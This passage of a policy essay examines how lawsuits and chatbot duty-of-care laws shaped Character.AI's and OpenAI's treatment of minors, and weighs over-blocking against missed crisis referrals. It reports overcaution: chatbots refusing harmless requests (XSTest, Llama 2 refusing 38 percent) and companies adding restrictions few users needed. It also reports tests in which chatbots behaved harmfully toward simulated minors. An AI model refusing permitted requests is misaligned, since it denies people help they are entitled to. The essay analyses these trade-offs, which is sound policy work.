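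### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

The clearest case of a company excluding a whole group is Character.AI, which announced in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company first limited minors to two hours a day, planned to lower that limit further, and would offer them videos, stories and streams instead. Australia's regulator, eSafety, confirms that the restriction took effect on 25 November.

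No chatbot statute required Character.AI to ban teens from talking to its chatbots. New York's companion law took effect the same month, and California's SB 243 was due to start in January, but both let children use companions if the company meets certain conditions. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, connects the ban to several suits accusing the company of endangering children. The company cited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. American and Australian regulators had begun questioning it that autumn, and senators had just proposed banning AI companions for minors.

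Lawsuits and publicity were probably the main causes, though the prospect of new laws added pressure. This gives the critics some support, because the families were suing partly in negligence, and "take reasonable care" is a very vague duty. A company facing such lawsuits can save money by excluding a whole group of users. For example, if an app earns $200,000 a year from minors and a single lawsuit would cost it $10 million, excluding them saves money once the yearly chance of such a lawsuit passes 2 percent.

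But excluding children may not have been excessive. When Liao and colleagues tested Character.AI a year later, its characters behaved harmfully at least five times in most simulated crises. A company that can't make its product safer than that has good reason to keep children away from it, whether the law is precise or vague.

The exclusion also fails to keep some minors out. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation (2026)*, a study of young people's use of Character.AI, describes the platform's age restrictions as weakly enforced and easy to evade with a false age, and reports anecdotally that young people still get in. A 15-year-old who signs up as an adult gets the adult product, without any protections the company built for teenagers.

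### OpenAI restricts teenagers' conversations

OpenAI continued to let teenagers use ChatGPT but changed what they could do with it. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes the plans OpenAI published on 2 September 2025, the week after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. The plans included stronger protections for teenagers and sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that applied safety rules more consistently.

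In January 2026 OpenAI began using software to estimate users' ages and giving those it judged to be under 18 a restricted version of ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* explains that adults mistaken for minors can prove their age with a selfie. It adds that OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the system, because it had promised adults some previously restricted content and first had to separate them from children. A company that sorts users by age may therefore block less for adults while blocking more for minors.

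The restrictions grew in August, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) set out safeguards on self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content, along with a rule against ChatGPT speaking romantically, suggesting that it has feelings or encouraging teenagers to depend on it emotionally. This closely resembles parts of Adam's Law, which became law three weeks later. The timing is consistent with OpenAI preparing for the law, answering the lawsuits or following its own judgment.

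The Youth AI Safety Institute found that after the August launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made. If legal pressure mainly caused over-blocking, ChatGPT should by then have been sending teenagers to helplines at even minor signs of trouble. Accounts registered to adults also never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

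OpenAI disputes the findings about parental alerts. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, the company said that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The testers replied that they had linked some accounts for long enough and still received no timely alert. The delay also wouldn't explain the missed referrals.

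A company can restrict its chatbot too much and still protect children too little. A ban on romantic language is fairly easy to write into a model's instructions, and reporters can check it in minutes. It is much harder to make the model recognise a child's indirect cry for help. A company under pressure will probably do the easy, visible things first, and these can include restrictions that few children needed.

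The same Chinese account also gives OpenAI's figures on gentler measures. When teenagers were shown a break reminder, nearly half of their conversations paused or ended within five minutes, although the figure doesn't show how many would have stopped anyway. Fewer than 2 percent used ChatGPT for more than three hours without stopping, so California's three-hour reminder affects few teenagers.

### British withdrawals and age checks

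Britain offers better evidence that a law can make services withdraw. In December 2024 the operator of LFGSS, a London cycling forum, announced that the forum would close because of the burden of the Online Safety Act, though volunteers later kept it running. Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, blocked British users in July 2025 and blamed the Act. Both cases show how a small service may respond when compliance costs more than its British users are worth, though neither service is a companion chatbot. The Act's safe harbor gives companies more certainty, but it didn't prevent this, because a company still has to read the codes, carry out risk assessments and pay for the recommended measures.

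Age checks for pornography also began in July 2025. An opinion piece in Reason (2025), an American libertarian magazine, claimed that the use of VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by up to 1,400 percent as people "flocked to unregulated platforms abroad". That figure is a peak, and people can also use a VPN to visit the same sites as before without showing identification. One of the Act's most specific requirements caused the rise, so the rise provides little evidence about the effects of vague duties.

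### Over-refusal before the laws

Companies were making chatbots refuse harmless requests before any of these laws applied to chatbots. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of them outright, while OpenAI's GPT-4 refused far fewer. Both companies are American and were subject to much the same law, so the difference must have come mostly from how they trained and instructed their models.

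Those models are long obsolete, and the questions were single messages with no emotional content. The recent tests by Peart and colleagues and by Liao and colleagues are much closer to real companion use, but they measure harmful replies and missed distress, not how often a chatbot needlessly interrupts somebody who is fine. There is no evidence yet from Australia's duty of care either, because companies probably won't have to comply until late 2027.

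The table sets out what probably caused each change.

| Change | Law at the time | Most likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | No chatbot statute required it | Lawsuits, publicity and regulators' questions |
| OpenAI announces safeguards for teenagers, September 2025 | No chatbot statute required it | The Raine lawsuit and publicity |
| OpenAI introduces age prediction, January 2026 | SB 243 protected only users known to be minors | Lawsuits, and a plan to loosen restrictions on adults |
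| OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | SB 243 in force, Adam's Law on its way | Lawsuits, expected legislation and company policy |
| Civitai blocks British users, July 2025 | Online Safety Act in force | The Act and the cost of complying with it |

The last case is the only one in which a company withdrew mainly because of a statutory design duty already in force. Statutes and bills may have played a part in the other cases, but the critics' prediction about duties of care for chatbots is still mostly untested.

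### What young people lose

Over-blocking does harm, whatever causes it. *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), found that 12 percent of American teenagers had got emotional support from a chatbot. Most of them were presumably not in a crisis. Ambrose points out that much of rural America has too few mental-health professionals, and that a chatbot is available when a child has nobody else to talk to or when the adults around them don't know how to help.

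Some teenagers describe this. *What Parents Can See (2026)*, which compares Reddit posts by teenagers and parents, quotes one who thinks of an AI as a close friend "since making friends here has been hard". Parents in the study worried about the same qualities that helped this teenager, the AI's unlimited patience and constant availability. About 9 percent of each group's discussion was about AI displacing other relationships, but the parents mostly meant that their children had stopped talking to them.

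Namvarpour and colleagues found teenagers who accepted some limits but objected to losing access entirely. One wrote that many used the apps for comfort, creativity and getting through hard moments, and mostly not for sexual content. Another recommended sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. A third stopped using a platform that asked for a face scan, fearing being hacked or identified. But another teenager told a character that they were underage, and it continued with sexual language and unwanted touching in the story. A company could satisfy all four by keeping the comfort and stopping the sexual behavior, but this would be harder to build than a ban.

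Young people can also lose privacy. Ambrose notes that many of them ask chatbots about sexuality, health or relationships because they feel unsafe asking at home. If a company responds to legal risk by sending transcripts to parents, a gay teenager with hostile parents may become too afraid to ask, even though the chatbot would still answer. Measuring refusals would not detect this.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her death is a strong argument against letting such conversations continue as usual. But if ChatGPT had refused to discuss the subject, she might have told nobody. A good reply would have kept her talking while doing everything possible to bring in another person.

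### The censorship objection

The opposition Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* also attacked the September draft for giving companies an incentive "to censor first and ask questions later". It objected to vague phrases such as "harmful practices", the lack of clear protection for journalism and political debate, and the minister's power to define new harms.

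One of its examples applies well to chatbots. The draft's list for children included material that promotes hostile attitudes towards women "or gender equality". A nervous company might therefore refuse an ordinary request, such as a 16-year-old asking for help arguing against gender quotas in a school debate, and the teenager would lose a good way to prepare.

Later changes to the bill addressed several of these objections, including the one about the minister's power. But the bill, at least, kept the catch-all for anything that may seriously harm a child, and that is vaguer than the phrases the opposition complained about.

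The day before the final vote, the American ambassador, David Brat, warned that "vaguely defined 'harms'" and fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue would push platforms to censor lawful speech, ABC News reported. He also complained about the burden on American companies, whose interests he represents. But he is right that the fines could be large. For a company with A$100 billion in revenue, the Greens' amendment raised the maximum from A$109 million to A$5 billion, about 46 times as much.

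However, the duty concerns a company's precautions as a whole, so a regulator should punish a company for having no sensible way to detect distress, not for failing to detect it once. If companies believe this, L for any single conversation is small, well below the maximum fine, and they have little reason to block it. Companies may not believe it in Australia, where individuals can now sue over their own injuries.

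The law researcher Michael Davis argues in UTS (2026) that a duty focused on systems can avoid many problems of free expression, because it regulates what a company builds rather than individual pieces of content. But the September draft defined safety largely through a list of harmful material, and Davis expected this to keep companies focused on taking content down. On this view, the list would cause more blocking than the general duty Parliament attached it to, which complicates the case for more specific duties.

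American civil liberties groups worry more about who gets excluded. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposes the CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill that would require parental permission for older teenagers. It argues that although the bill disclaims any requirement to check ages, it would press companies to do so because their obligations would depend on knowing who is a minor. EFF also points out that a 17-year-old needs no permission from the government or a parent to borrow a library book on a subject they might ask a chatbot about. The comparison is fair for a factual question, but less convincing for a companion chatbot that remembers the teenager and writes back every night.

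Ambrose would replace broad duties with targeted rules, such as SB 243's crisis protocol. But Ambrose also asks whether a conversation about sexual orientation counts as a "sexual conversation", and whether one about a war counts as "violent". A rule that names a topic can be as unclear about borderline conversations as a duty of care, and a company that fears a penalty will block them.

### Replies and how much of them is law

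Legislators can reduce over-blocking by penalizing firms less for good-faith failures to block harmful content, penalizing them more for blocking acceptable content, or asking for precautions that don't block anything. They have already enacted several measures of these kinds.

| Reply | How it reduces over-blocking | In enacted law? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | Lowers L for a company that follows a code | Yes, in Britain's Online Safety Act |
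| Duty to consider free expression | Gives the company a legal reason to count C | Yes, in the same Act |
| Protected subjects | Removes the duty to suppress certain material | Yes, in Adam's Law, and in the bill that became Australia's Act |
| Weighing privacy | Limits how closely a company must watch conversations | Yes in Britain. Australia's September draft included it |
| Rules on features | Limits hours, memory or notifications, whatever the topic | Yes, in Adam's Law from July 2027 |
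| Penalty for each wrong block | Raises C directly | Not in any of the chatbot statutes described here |

The British provisions are the most complete. Section 22 of the Online Safety Act requires user-to-user services to have particular regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy when they choose safety measures, and search services have a similar duty. But most companion chatbots aren't covered yet, because a standalone companion is neither kind of service. Even where the duty applies, a company could probably satisfy it by recording that it had considered freedom of expression before blocking something. Davis notes that the European Union's Digital Services Act gives a central place to risks to fundamental rights, including free expression, whereas Australia's draft did not.

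Rules on features almost entirely avoid the need to judge which topics are dangerous. A company can turn off notifications at night without deciding whether a conversation about depression is dangerous, and a teenager can still have that conversation during the day. Ambrose objects that time limits restrict access to speech and that children can evade them with a second account. Both objections have some force, but a child who has used up an hour's limit can come back the next day, unlike one the company has excluded. Children can evade exclusion too. According to the Liberal Party, eSafety found that Australia's ban on social media for under-16s had reduced the share using it by only 4.4 percentage points after three months.

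Excluding material from the duty works less well for chatbots than for publishers. An exclusion for frank health information means a company needn't suppress it, but doesn't require the company to provide any. A company that finds the whole subject troublesome can still have its chatbot decline to discuss it.

A penalty for wrong blocks would deal with the imbalance most directly. With L at 99, raising C from 1 to 11 would bring the threshold back from 1 percent to 10 percent. But legislators would find it hard to fine a company for each wrong refusal. Someone would have to decide which refusals were wrong, and American courts might hold that a company has a First Amendment right to refuse.

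A regulator could get much the same effect by setting two pass marks, one for noticing troubled users and one for leaving other users alone. A company then couldn't pass by blocking everybody. Peart and colleagues' scripts already mix signs of depression with requests for recipes, so a tester could run the same scripts with the signs removed and count how often the chatbot interrupts someone who only wants a recipe.
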